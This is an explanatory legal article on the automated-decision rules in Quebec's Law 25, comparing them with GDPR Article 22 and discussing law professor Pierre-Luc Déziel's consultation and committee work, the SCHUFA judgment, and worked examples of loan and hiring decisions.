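# Pierre-Luc Déziel on Quebec's Law 25 and decisions based exclusively on automated processing

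## Quebec's rules on automated decisions and the European article they are compared with

Pierre-Luc Déziel is a law professor at Université Laval in Quebec City whose research, according to IID's profile *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, concerns the effect of information technology on privacy rights in Canada. His view of Quebec's rules on automated decisions matters because, as IID's *A White Paper on the Challenges of Privacy* reports, he helped prepare the OBVIA white paper, in which researchers answered a 2020 consultation on AI by the province's privacy regulator, the year before the legislature adopted those rules. (IID is the university's institute for AI and data research; OBVIA is an observatory on the social impacts of AI and digital technology.)

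The rules concern decisions that software makes about a person without significant human involvement, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Quebec has one privacy law for businesses, the Private Sector Act, and another for ministries, municipalities and other public bodies, the Access Act. In 2021, a reform widely known as Law 25 added almost the same rule to both, as section 12.1 of the Private Sector Act and section 65.2 of the Access Act.

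Quebec's rules on automated decisions are usually compared with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), invites the comparison in *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), its five-yearly report to the legislature. There, the CAI credits Law 25 with bringing Quebec up to the European standard, which it describes as the most recognized and advanced of the moment. However, Law 25 allows automated decisions and attaches duties to them, while the GDPR starts by restricting them and then lists exceptions.

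### What section 12.1 requires of a business

The duty applies to any business that uses personal information to make "a decision based exclusively on an automated processing of such information", in the official English wording as enacted (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Laws and Regulations*, 2022). "Exclusively" means, roughly, that no human had a real influence on the outcome.

If a lender's software refuses an online loan application and no employee looks at the file before the refusal goes out, the lender must tell the applicant that it reached the decision by automated processing alone. It must do so no later than when it tells her the outcome, so if the software refuses her on Monday and the lender writes to her on Thursday, it has until Thursday. A bulletin from the law firm Fasken, *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* (2024), paraphrases the duty as notice at or before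 the time of the decision, which is slightly stricter than the text of the law.

The explanation comes only if she asks for it. On request, the lender must tell her:

1. what personal information it used to render the decision;
2. the reasons for the decision, and "the principal factors and parameters" that led to it;
3. that she has the right to have that information corrected.

The third item is a duty to tell her about her right to rectification, which is set out in section 28. That section lets a person demand correction of information that is inaccurate, incomplete or equivocal, or that the business had no legal authority to collect, communicate or keep. She can correct the information used to make the decision. If the lender's file shows an income of $30,000 when she earns $80,000, she can have the figure changed, but section 12.1 does not expressly require the lender to run the application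 again afterwards.

Finally, the lender must give her the opportunity to submit observations to a member of its personnel "who is in a position to review the decision". This duty is in a separate paragraph from the list of things she can request, so she can submit observations without first asking for reasons.

Under section 11, according to Lavery's *Amended Private Sector Act*, an unofficial consolidation by a Quebec law firm, a business must ensure that personal information is up to date and accurate when it uses the information to make a decision about someone. Law 25 added that the business must keep the information for at least one year after the decision. Without that minimum, a lender could delete the data the day after refusing a loan and have little left with which to explain the refusal if the applicant asked.

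Section 12.1 is in a division of the Act that does not apply to personal information that is public by law, or to information about a person's role in a business, such as a job title or work email address. The French version of the section is also slightly looser than the English about who makes the decision. In Lavery's French consolidation, *Loi sur la protection des renseignements personnels dans le secteur privé*, the rule covers a business that uses personal information "afin que soit rendue une décision" (in order that a decision be rendered), while in the English version the business uses the information "to render" one. The French wording is therefore a better fit for a company that passes customer data to an outside scoring firm and receives a decision back.

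Law 25 covers profiling in a separate provision and defines it as collecting and using personal information to assess characteristics of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health or behaviour. Under section 8.1 of the Private Sector Act, a business that uses technology capable of profiling to collect information from someone must first tell that person about the technology and the means available to activate the profiling function, even if no decision follows.

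### What changes for public bodies

Section 65.2 refers to a "public body" instead of an enterprise. The notice, the list of things available on request and the opportunity to submit observations are otherwise the same.

The surrounding provisions differ between businesses and public bodies. Both must carry out a privacy impact assessment, a study of a project's consequences for privacy, before they acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that handles personal information. A business must consult its privacy officer from the outset, and a public body must consult its committee on access to information and privacy. The accuracy rule is slightly stricter for public bodies. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's guidance sheet for them, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, the information must be complete as well as accurate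 and up to date.

The first paragraph of section 65.2 requires notice only that the decision rests exclusively on automated processing. The statute leaves to inference whether the notice must also mention the right to submit observations. The same government sheet lists that right among the things a public body must tell everyone, along with the practical details needed to use it, such as the contact information of the employee who will receive the observations. This reading is sensible, since the right is of little use to someone who hasn't been told about it. Section 12.1 has the same structure, so the reading would carry over to businesses, although the sheet addresses only public bodies.

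It also recommends, but does not require, an algorithmic impact analysis, particularly to avoid bias. The CAI wants the law to require one. Recommendation 45 of its 2026 report would add such an analysis to the privacy impact assessment for any project involving an AI system meant to make automated decisions about people.

### From Bill 64 to September 2023

The reform began as Bill 64, which the Quebec government introduced on 12 June 2020. Its sponsor was Sonia LeBel, then the minister responsible for access to information. The legislature's record, Assemblée nationale du Québec's *An Act to modernize legislative provisions* (2021), lists four days of hearings before the Committee on Institutions, on 22, 23, 24 and 29 September 2020. Simon Jolin-Barrette took over as sponsor on 22 September, and Éric Caire succeeded him in February 2021.

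The Assembly approved the principle of the bill by 120 to 0 on 20 October 2020. The committee reported it back with amendments on 14 September 2021, and the Assembly adopted it by 116 to 0 on 21 September. It received assent the next day.

Under section 175, Law 25 came into force on 22 September 2023, with some exceptions. Some duties, such as reporting data breaches to the CAI, started a year earlier, and the right to receive one's data in a portable format started a year later. The provisions that create sections 12.1 and 65.2 are not among the exceptions, so they took effect on 22 September 2023. Businesses and public bodies therefore had two years to identify which decisions they were leaving entirely to software.

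### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. Under its Article 22, a person has a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union read the provision as a prohibition in principle, which a company must respect even if the person never invokes the right.

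Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, meaning the organization that determines why and how to use the data;
- EU or national law authorizes the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, an organization relying on contract or consent must provide its own safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

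Paragraph 4 adds a limit for special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and political opinions. Even when one of the exceptions applies, an organization may not base the decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

The duties to inform are in Articles 13, 14 and 15. All three use nearly the same formula. The organization must disclose the existence of automated decision-making and, at least for decisions that fall under Article 22, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. What separates the articles is timing:

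- Article 13 applies when an organization collects data from the person directly, and it must provide the information at that moment.
- Article 14 covers data from other sources and allows a reasonable period of at most one month, or less if the organization contacts the person or discloses the data sooner.
- Article 15 lets the person ask at any time. It also entitles them to a copy of their data and to be told of the right to rectification.

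Fasken describes the wording of Article 15 as similar to that of section 12.1. The two are similar on the explanation a person can request, but less so on the notice. In Quebec, the notice concerns a particular decision, and the person receives it no later than the result. The European notice is given when data is collected, often in a privacy policy, so the person may receive it months before any decision, or no decision may follow at all.

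If the lender in the earlier example were in Lyon, it would need one of the exceptions, most plausibly contract or consent. It would also have to tell the applicant about the automated decision-making when she filled in the form. After the refusal, she could ask for information about the logic involved, as in Quebec, but she could also contest the outcome and demand that a human intervene.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

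The European text may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the package would amend the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and AI to cut compliance costs for businesses.

The Commission proposed to rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The opening right not to be subject to a solely automated decision would be replaced by a rule that organizations may take such decisions, where they have legal or similarly significant effects, only in the three cases that are now exceptions. Much of this is a change of form, but the contract case would change in substance, because a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. At present, an applicant can argue that a lender with loan officers on staff did not need to leave the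 decision to software. The amendment would greatly weaken that argument. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would remain.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament will next negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, in talks called the trilogue. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White highlights the Council's aims of keeping the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, streamlining AI training and modernizing the cookie rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also mentions new wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing the details that identify a person with a code. The final wording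 of Article 22 depends on the trilogue, and the 2016 text applies until an amendment takes effect.

The table sets that text beside Quebec's.

| | Quebec: sections 12.1 and 65.2 | EU: Article 22, with Articles 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The decision may go ahead, subject to duties toward the person | Prohibition in principle, with exceptions |
| Effect on the person | The text sets no threshold | Legal or similarly significant effect |
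| Grounds for deciding by machine alone | The sections require none | Contract, authorizing law or explicit consent |
| Notice | No later than when the person learns of the decision | When the organization collects the data, or within a month at most if the data come from elsewhere |
| Available on request | Information used; reasons, principal factors and parameters; existence of the right to correction | Copy of the data; meaningful information about the logic, significance and envisaged consequences; existence of the right to rectification |
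| Human involvement afterwards | Opportunity to submit observations to a staff member in a position to review the decision | Human intervention, expression of a point of view and contestation, in contract and consent cases |
| Sensitive data | No separate rule in these sections | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, with safeguards |
| Status | In force since 22 September 2023 | Applicable since 25 May 2018; amendment under negotiation |

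## What Déziel has said and written about AI and personal information

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (CAI), was working on automated decisions before the government introduced Bill 64. On 5 February 2020, it asked industry, AI researchers and civil society to comment on the 17 draft principles in its *Intelligence artificielle*. Déziel contributed to one of the responses, the OBVIA white paper, and testified on the bill in September.

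### The CAI's draft principles

The CAI preferred technologically neutral law and did not want special rules for AI. Technologically neutral law regulates what an organization does with personal information, whatever software it uses. Section 12.1 takes the same approach, since it refers to automated processing and does not mention AI.

Four of the proposals are close to what the legislature later adopted:

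- **Notice:** when an organization collects information from someone, it should say if it will use the information to make an automatic decision, to build a profile or to infer other things about the person.
- **Explanation:** a person should be able to obtain the most important factors and parameters behind a decision, the logic of the automated mechanism, and a list of the personal information used.
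- **Review:** a person should have the right to demand that a human review a decision first made by an AI system.
- **Correction:** the right to rectification should extend to information that an organization had no legal authority to infer.

The CAI wanted human review because an algorithm trained on biased data may reproduce the bias, and because a decision may rest on a prediction with a doubtful basis or leave out something relevant. In the text that introduces the principle, the CAI limited the right to human intervention to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the same threshold as in Article 22.

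Section 12.1 has no such threshold, so it covers more decisions than the CAI had in mind. But it gives the person less: a later notice, no explanation of the mechanism's logic, and a chance to submit observations instead of a right to a review.

The CAI also considered inferred information, meaning new information that an organization produces from what it already holds. In the CAI's view, an inference about an identifiable person is personal information like any other. It rejected the argument, made by some people, that an organization does not "collect" what its algorithm infers and that privacy law therefore does not apply to such information.

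Correcting an inference is harder than correcting a fact. If a lender's software gives an applicant a 70% chance of missing a payment, she can hardly prove the figure wrong before she has had the loan. The CAI therefore suggested that people should not have to show that an inference is inaccurate, incomplete or equivocal, or, alternatively, that they should have a separate right to change a judgment an automated system has made about them. The right to correction in section 28 still uses the words "inaccurate, incomplete or equivocal".

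### The OBVIA white paper

To answer the CAI, OBVIA consulted some of its members, and the white paper collects the opinions of researchers in law, computer engineering and health. IID lists Déziel, Richard Khoury and Philippe Després among the participants. According to Justicia's *Rethinking the protection of personal information* (2020), the white paper also includes detailed comments from the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal. The white paper aimed to explain the legal and technical issues in terms most people could follow, and to propose a common approach across disciplines for protecting personal information in Quebec.

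Neither IID nor Justicia links any opinion in the white paper to a particular contributor. Déziel worked on a response to the CAI's principles, but the positions in it are the group's, so it would be a mistake to quote one as his.

The same caution applies to the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec's summary of the responses, *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021), which does not name the respondents, so readers cannot tell which comments came from OBVIA. The summary does show how the people the CAI consulted responded to its proposals.

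Most respondents accepted the principles on notice and explanation but disagreed about implementation, especially about trade secrets. Respondents distinguished what an organization owes the public from what it owes a regulator. A regulator might need the source code and the full database behind an algorithm, while a citizen might receive only an outline of how the system reached its decision. The CAI agreed with this distinction.

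Most also supported the right to human review, although some thought the existing right to rectification already implied it. One respondent wanted to go further and let people object to the processing of their information, at least where the risk was high. This right would have applied to any use of personal information, whether or not it led to a decision. The CAI observed that Bill 64 contained no right to object. Other respondents wanted to exclude automated decisions from some areas, such as the work of courts.

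Respondents disagreed about correction. Some would have required the organization to prove that its inference, or even its automated decision, was right. Others would have required the person to show harm first, or to have the information reviewed before asking for a review of the decision.

### Déziel's testimony on Bill 64

Déziel appeared before the Committee on Institutions on 24 September 2020 and spoke for 45 minutes, according to IID's *Our researcher Pierre-Luc Déziel in a parliamentary committee*. The Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Briefs tabled under the order to the committee* (2020) lists 49 written briefs on the bill, none under his name.

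The *Summary of Special Consultations and Public Hearings on Québec's Bill 64*, by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais (BLG), records Déziel's views on anonymization, access to data for research, the CAI's powers and the right to be forgotten. It has no entry for him on automated decisions, though it has one for the insurance industry's representatives. BLG describes the document as a high-level overview, so he may have discussed the subject without it being recorded there.

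Déziel's first concern was when data stops identifying anyone. He found the bill's definition of depersonalized information too vague and recommended one based on how likely it is that someone could identify a person from the data. He pointed to Ontario's health legislation, which sets a specific threshold for this. He also told the committee that researchers can often make the risk very low but can almost never eliminate it. The law could therefore count data as anonymized even if a small risk remained.

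The CAI had the same doubt, but it recommended removing the notion of anonymized information from the bill, or at least writing the criteria into the law, because AI makes it easier to re-identify people. Déziel's proposal is more useful to researchers, who need a category whose criteria they can meet. It also makes the threshold harder to set, since a risk that is small today may grow as re-identification tools improve.

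His testimony was most detailed on research. Under the existing system, researchers who wanted personal information without consent had to get the CAI's authorization, which was slow. Bill 64 reduced the CAI's role, but Déziel did not think this would help, because researchers would have to interpret the law themselves. He argued that they lack the expertise and that different teams would read the law differently, which would make its application unpredictable and cause new delays.

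He also said that researchers must submit a project with a specific methodology to request data, but often need to see the data before they can write one. He proposed authorizing a broader research program instead. Researchers would first take privacy training, and auditors would regularly check how they used the information. The CAI could do these audits if it had the resources.

This reflected a more general objection to holding researchers to rules made for businesses and public bodies. Those rules limit an organization to the information it needs for a stated purpose. Déziel suggested a looser standard for researchers, letting them use information that is pertinent, because they are studying something unknown and cannot say exactly what they will need. BLG records this as an argument about research only, so it should not be read as support for letting a lender feed whatever seems pertinent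 into a credit model.

Asked about the CAI's new powers, Déziel called them necessary. He liked that the CAI could set administrative penalties according to the size of the organization and the gravity of the offence, but insisted that it needed more resources. Respondents to the CAI's consultation had raised the same worry, noting that AI experts were scarce and in heavy demand. Déziel also wanted the CAI's mission to include advancing research, which he thought would help it balance privacy against scientific progress. The two proposals are in some tension, since a regulator with a duty to promote research may audit researchers less strictly.

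Déziel did not oppose a right to be forgotten. He was not worried that it would restrict free speech, because he trusted judges to balance the two.

### The argument against relying on individual control

When the government introduced the bill, it promised to give citizens back full control of their personal information (Cabinet de la ministre de la Justice, *Projet de loi 64*, 2020). Sections 12.1 and 65.2 fit that promise because they leave it to each person to act on what she learns.

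Other scholars have questioned whether control of this kind can protect people from predictive software. Auclair (2023), in *Penser la protection de la vie privée*, argued that it cannot do so adequately, and favoured rules on use. Auclair was at Déziel's university, but the argument is Auclair's own. Tessono, in a text for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, examined how software sorts people into groups. Taken together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

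1. Predictive tools use large quantities of data to infer things about individuals.
2. In doing so they sort people into groups. These groups need not match race, gender, disability or any other category that the law protects, and the analysts may not know that the groups exist.
3. A tool can treat a group worse without exposing the personal information of anyone in it.
4. It is therefore hard for a member of the group to find out that someone has profiled her or discriminated against her.
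5. A law that relies on each person to control her own information will miss much of this harm.

Suppose a lender's model has learned from past loans that people who apply after midnight default more often. An applicant who works night shifts fills in the form at 2 a.m., and the software rejects her application. The pattern came from other people's loans, which she can't control. Her own information is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She belongs to a group that no discrimination law mentions and that she has never heard of.

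The best reply is that she does have some control when the group starts to affect her. If the CAI is right that an inference about an identifiable person is personal information, privacy law covers the label "high risk" in her file. She would also learn from the notice under section 12.1 that software alone refused her, and she could then ask for the factors behind the decision, which should include the time of her application. She could then explain to an employee of the lender that she works nights.

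This deals fairly well with the fourth step, at least for decisions that fall under the section. It does less for the fifth, because she learns only about her own file. To find out whether the midnight rule mostly excludes nurses, cleaners or recent immigrants, someone would need figures on thousands of applicants, and section 12.1 gives no individual a right to those. The rule would also stay in place even if the lender made an exception for her.

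Several respondents to the CAI's consultation made the related argument that an AI system can put individuals or a whole community at risk even if it uses no personal information after training. In response, the CAI recommended that organizations analyze an automated decision system's effect on all fundamental rights before putting it into service, which Law 25 does not require. Such an analysis would catch the midnight rule more reliably than a series of individual complaints, provided that the people doing it looked for groups beyond the familiar ones.

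### What his testimony implies for section 12.1

None of the views BLG attributes to Déziel directly addresses section 12.1, but one can infer some tests for a rule on automated decisions from his arguments about anonymization, research and the CAI.

One question is whether the people who must apply the rule can understand it without a lawyer. Déziel objected to making researchers interpret the law for themselves, and section 12.1 puts businesses in much the same position. A small lender has to decide for itself whether a refusal is still exclusively automated if an employee glances at each file before it goes out. If two lenders with identical procedures reach opposite answers, their customers will have different rights. For researchers, Déziel proposed training followed by regular audits, which could work for lenders too.

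His view of anonymization suggests a second test, which is whether the definition of "exclusively" allows for degrees. Purely automated decisions are rare, as is perfectly anonymized data. People choose the software, set the score below which it refuses an application, and sometimes look at the result. If any human involvement took a decision outside the definition, the section would apply to few decisions, much as a definition of anonymized data that tolerated no risk would cover almost no data. Déziel's answer for data was a threshold, and the equivalent for decisions would be a statement of how much influence a human must have had for a decision not to count as exclusively automated.

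He also accepted that penalties should vary with an organization's size and the seriousness of what it did. The duties in section 12.1 do not vary in this way. A bank that refuses a mortgage and a shop whose software denies someone a discount must give the same notice. Whether that is a flaw depends partly on the cost of compliance, which is small for a standard notice and larger for an explanation of a complicated model.

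Déziel supported the CAI's new powers on condition that it received the resources to use them. That condition matters here because an applicant who never gets the notice will probably not know that software refused her, so she has no reason to complain. The CAI would have to find the breach itself, with staff who know how to examine a scoring model.

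## Which decisions are covered, and when the person must be told

Neither section 12.1 nor section 65.2 defines "decision" or "exclusively". For public bodies, the Gouvernement du Québec has turned the rule's conditions into four questions:

1. Is the body making a decision about a natural person?
2. Will the decision have effects on that person?
3. Does it rest on personal information?
4. Does it rest exclusively on automated processing?

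If the answer to any of these questions is no, section 65.2 does not apply. The provision for businesses has the same wording on these points, so businesses can use the questions too.

### A decision that affects someone

The government interprets "decision" broadly, to include choosing a solution, reaching a conclusion about a specific situation and picking between several possibilities. Most of the effects it gives as examples are serious, such as the cancellation of a contract, the rejection of a job application or a change in someone's access to health services. The list also includes both accepting and refusing a loan or grant application, so a public body must give a student whose bursary is approved by its software the same notice as one who is refused.

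The statute mentions only a decision, and the guidance adds that the decision must have an effect. Unlike Article 22, the guidance sets no minimum size for that effect. If an online shop's software withholds a 5% coupon from a customer because of her purchase history, the decision affects her slightly. Article 22 would almost certainly not apply, but section 12.1, read literally, would.

Some advisers have proposed a threshold. The advertising association IAB Canada (2022), for example, told companies to focus on decisions with a material, direct or significant impact on a person. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the text of the law does not exempt other decisions.

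In a 2020 consultation by the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (CAI), some experts suggested separating high-risk from low-risk processing, as the GDPR does. The CAI replied that Bill 64 already adjusted its duties to some extent, because some of them applied only to automated decisions or profiling. But in *L'IA au travail* (2025), a brief to the labour ministry, the CAI listed among the rules' weaknesses the lack of any criterion for how substantial an action must be to count as a decision.

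The lack of a threshold for how significant a decision must be does less harm in Quebec than it would in Europe. Article 22 prohibits decisions, so without a threshold it would cover a shop's automated decision to offer a coupon, and the shop would have to find a legal exception. In Quebec, the shop only has to tell the customer and answer her if she asks. The *Mémoire sur le Projet de loi n°64* (2020), a brief from the Jeune Barreau de Montréal, the city's association of young lawyers, called the bill a watered-down version of Article 22 for this reason among others. It recommended a real right not to be subject to automated decisions. If the legislature adopted such a right, it would need a threshold too.

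### Personal information

This condition excludes little. Information is personal if it concerns a natural person and allows someone to identify that person, and in the CAI's view that includes what software infers about her. IAB Canada notes that anonymous and aggregate information are not personal information. A supermarket must therefore notify a shopper if its software uses her loyalty card data to set a price for her, but not if the software cuts the price of bread for everyone at 6 p.m. based on the day's total sales.

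Decisions about very small businesses are harder to classify. When a self-employed plumber applies for a loan through her company and is refused, the decision is formally about the company, though the software may have relied on her own credit history. Sections 12.1 and 65.2 do not extend the right to human review to legal persons, but one respondent to the CAI's consultation wanted the law to do so because the line between owner and company is so blurred.

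### Exclusively automated processing

According to the Gouvernement du Québec, a decision is exclusively automated if no human intervention has a real effect on it. A decision can therefore be exclusively automated even if a person takes part in the process.

Guillaume Caron of the accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton reads the law the same way, explaining in *Law 25* that the human intervention must be significant, and that a technical step or an automatic validation without real decision-making power does not count. According to Fasken's *Bill 64*, the rule does not apply if, for example, software merely prepares a report for a bank employee, who then decides whether to approve the loan.

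IAB Canada uses a different test, which requires that no human intervene before the automated processing is applied. Taken literally, this test concerns the wrong moment. A clerk who types a paper application into the computer intervenes before the processing but has no influence on what the software does with the application.

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR raises the same difficulty, and European commentary is more precise about it. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing writes that a decision is not solely automated only if a person has the power to review the result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power. Programming the software or helping to train it does not count. Quebec needs a similar exclusion, since people design every system and no decision would otherwise be exclusively automated.

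Many cases fall between an employee who reads nothing and one who studies the whole file. The Commission d'accès à l'information warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, when someone approves a system's proposal without examining the full analysis. It does not say how much bias would make the human's role meaningless. Useful evidence would include how long the employee spends on a file, what she sees besides the score, and whether her employer lets her depart from it. How often she disagrees is weaker evidence, since she may have good reasons to agree with good software most of the time.

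### A CV filter, an insurance premium and a clerk

One of Caron's examples of an automated system is employer software that rejects every CV showing less than five years' experience. A recruiter chose the five years, but nobody considered the individual candidate, so the decision is exclusively automated, even though the software is simple. IAB Canada's advice to concentrate on advanced technologies such as machine learning could mislead an employer, because a filter like this may be a single line in a spreadsheet. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply as well, since the regulation's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention.

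An automated insurance premium also meets the conditions if software sets it from the customer's age, address and claims history, and no underwriter has real influence over it. The premium affects the customer's finances, and financial effects are on the government's list. According to BLG, the insurers' bureau, the Bureau d'assurance du Canada, told the committee in 2020 that most insurance decisions are automated, that the bill did not distinguish between types of automated processing, and that the duties could be particularly burdensome for insurers. It asked for some flexibility.

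The bureau was right about the scope. Its complaint about the burden is more convincing for explanations than for the notice, which an insurer can add to every quote at almost no cost. But customers will soon stop reading a sentence that appears on every quote. A threshold like the European one would remove some of these notices, but it would also lead to disputes over which premiums affect people significantly. An extra $15 a year probably doesn't, while a premium so high that someone has to give up her car probably does.

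In the third case, a clerk at a lender clicks "approve" on every result without opening the file. She has no real effect on the outcome, so the lender must notify the applicant. This is hard to prove, because the applicant sees a letter signed by a person, and only the lender knows that the clerk handled 400 files that morning. A lender that wanted to avoid the rules could hire such a clerk cheaply and describe her work as a review.

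### A score that another firm acts on: the SCHUFA judgment

Lenders often buy credit scores from a specialized company, and the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether the lender or the scoring company makes the decision. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA (C-634/21)* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) describes the facts. A person identified only as OQ applied for a loan. The lender obtained a score from SCHUFA, a German company that uses statistics to estimate how likely people are to meet their future payments, and refused the loan based on that score.

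OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it had used and to erase the incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general explanation of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's request for an order against SCHUFA. OQ then sued in Wiesbaden, where the administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

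The Court answered that it was, provided the lender relies decisively on the score. De Cooman and Dejaer state the condition a little more strictly: the lender must base its decision exclusively or almost exclusively on the score. The difference matters for a loan officer who gives the score great weight but also looks at the applicant's payslips. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender's decision were the only one, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the score was calculated.

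In Quebec, a lender whose system automatically refuses everyone below a certain score has made an exclusively automated decision and must notify the applicant, whoever calculated the score. It is uncertain whether the scoring company has duties of its own, especially when a loan officer considers the score before refusing the loan.

There are decent arguments that Quebec's law covers a company that produces a score for a client to use in a decision. The sections do not define "decision", and the government's phrase about reaching a conclusion on a specific situation could describe a score. The French wording of section 12.1 is looser and could also cover a company whose client makes the decision. A Quebec lender must give the principal factors behind a refusal on request but may know only the score it bought, so the gap that worried the Court also exists in Quebec.

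But the rest of section 12.1 fits a scoring company badly. The deadline for the notice depends on when the business informs the person of the decision, and a scoring company informs only its client. Its staff can correct a score after reading the applicant's observations, but they cannot grant the loan. A Quebec court could follow SCHUFA, but it would have to stretch these provisions. It seems more likely to hold the lender responsible and examine closely whether the loan officer had any real influence over the decision.

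### Decisions that software only helps to make

If the loan officer had real influence on the decision, the applicant gets no notice under section 12.1, however much the score contributed. Quebec's consumer protection office, the Office de la protection du consommateur, objected to this in 2020. BLG reports that the office asked why the bill limited the notice to exclusively automated decisions, since it thought businesses should tell consumers every time they use their information to make a decision.

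The office had identified a real weakness, but its remedy is too broad because almost every decision a business makes about a customer uses some information about her. Even a shopkeeper who accepts a return after looking at the receipt does this. The office also told the committee that consumers already faced a deluge of information and that what they receive should be relevant. Requiring businesses to tell people only about decisions in which software played a substantial part would address both concerns better.

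European law shows what a duty to explain decisions checked by a human might look like. De Cooman and Dejaer point out that the EU's AI Act treats AI credit scoring as high-risk and requires effective human oversight, which may mean the decision is no longer solely automated. They conclude that if a human effectively checks each case beforehand, the applicant loses the GDPR right to information about the system's logic but gains a right under the AI Act to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Quebec's sections 12.1 and 65.2 provide no such alternative right.

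The CAI took up the same weakness in its January 2025 brief. Employers can use AI to score candidates, assign shifts, evaluate performance, predict who will look for another job, and apply sanctions or bonuses. In many of these cases a manager makes the final decision, so the rules do not apply. The Commission d'accès à l'information made several recommendations that would change this:

- Employers and other organizations would describe every use of AI or surveillance technology in their privacy policy, including the system's name, the information it uses and produces, and the main factors behind its results.
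- Employers would tell employees that they intend to use partly or fully automated decisions as soon as they have confirmed the plan.
- The law would require the algorithmic impact analysis that the CAI had sought since 2020, for partly automated decisions too.
- The law would prohibit some uses outright, including fully automated decisions with major effects on employees. The CAI gives dismissal as an example.

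The last proposal, at least as the CAI states it, would go further than Article 22 because it mentions no exception for consent or contract. There is good reason to leave out consent, since employees may feel obliged to agree to what their employer asks, as the CAI notes elsewhere in the brief.

A later report from the CCTM, an advisory committee on labour, put more weight on existing law. According to Lavery, its recommendations of 29 April 2026 include applying Quebec's current labour and employment law to AI and preserving the essential role of human judgment in automated decision-making. Human judgment would protect employees from the worst errors, but under the present definition it would also exempt more decisions from the duty to inform.

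### What the notice achieves

In the notice, the business only has to state that software alone made the decision. Without this, a refused applicant cannot tell whether anyone considered her file. The CAI can check compliance fairly easily by reading the lender's standard letter. Fasken reports that, under the bill as introduced, a business that failed to inform people risked a penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

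The applicant must request the information used and the reasons, which the Commission d'accès à l'information considers a weakness of the rules. A letter stating that the decision "was based exclusively on automated processing" does little for someone who doesn't know that the law lets her ask for more. Employees may know this and still not ask, for fear of reprisals. Critics of privacy law had already questioned its reliance on individual initiative, which is therefore most of a problem for people with the least power. A business could reduce the problem by including the main reasons in the letter, or at least a link to request them.

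The timing of the notice also limits what a loan applicant can do. If she learned before applying that no human would read her application, she could choose another lender or explain in advance why her income dropped last year. The principles that the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec proposed in 2020 would have helped her. The Commission proposed that organizations give notice when they collect information and disclose an AI system as soon as someone interacts directly with it.

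Many employers never reply to the job applicants they reject, and they could argue that notice never fell due because they never communicated a decision. The better reading is that they still owe notice, since otherwise an employer could avoid the duty by not replying. But the text does not settle the point, and a candidate rejected by the five-year filter may hear nothing.

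## Learning the reasons and having the decision reviewed

Suppose Nadia, who lives in Quebec, applies online for a $12,000 car loan. The lender's software estimates each applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone above 8%. It estimates Nadia's chance at 11%. The lender emails her that it has refused the loan and that software alone made the decision.

The software used four pieces of information about her: her income of $52,000, her five months at her current address, her credit card balance at 90% of its limit, and a missed phone payment last spring. The missed payment comes from a credit agency's report and is wrong, because she had cancelled the phone contract and the company kept billing her by mistake.

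### What Nadia can ask for

Under section 12.1, Nadia can ask which information the lender used, which would reveal the phone bill. She can also ask for the reasons and principal factors, which should tell her how much the bill mattered. The section sets no deadline for these answers, but an ordinary request for access or correction has one under section 32 of the Private Sector Act (current text in Québec Official Publisher, *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*, 1993). The lender's privacy officer must reply to such a request in writing within 30 days, and a failure to reply counts as a refusal. Nadia would do well to request a copy of her file at the same time.

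Section 19 gives Nadia another way to learn about the refusal, because the lender consulted a credit report. If she asks, the lender must show her the content of the report and tell her whether it refused the loan on that basis. This applies even when a loan officer makes the decision, so it helps some people excluded from section 12.1 because a human had real influence. But Nadia would not learn how much weight the lender gave each entry in the report.

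If the lender won't correct the record of the missed payment, Nadia can take the dispute to the CAI. The lender must then prove that the information needs no correction, unless Nadia supplied it herself or someone else supplied it with her consent. Since applicants usually consent to a credit check, she would probably have to prove the mistake.

If Nadia lived in Lyon, Article 12 of the GDPR would give the lender one month to respond to her request, including any request for an explanation, and up to two more months if the request was complex.

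### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

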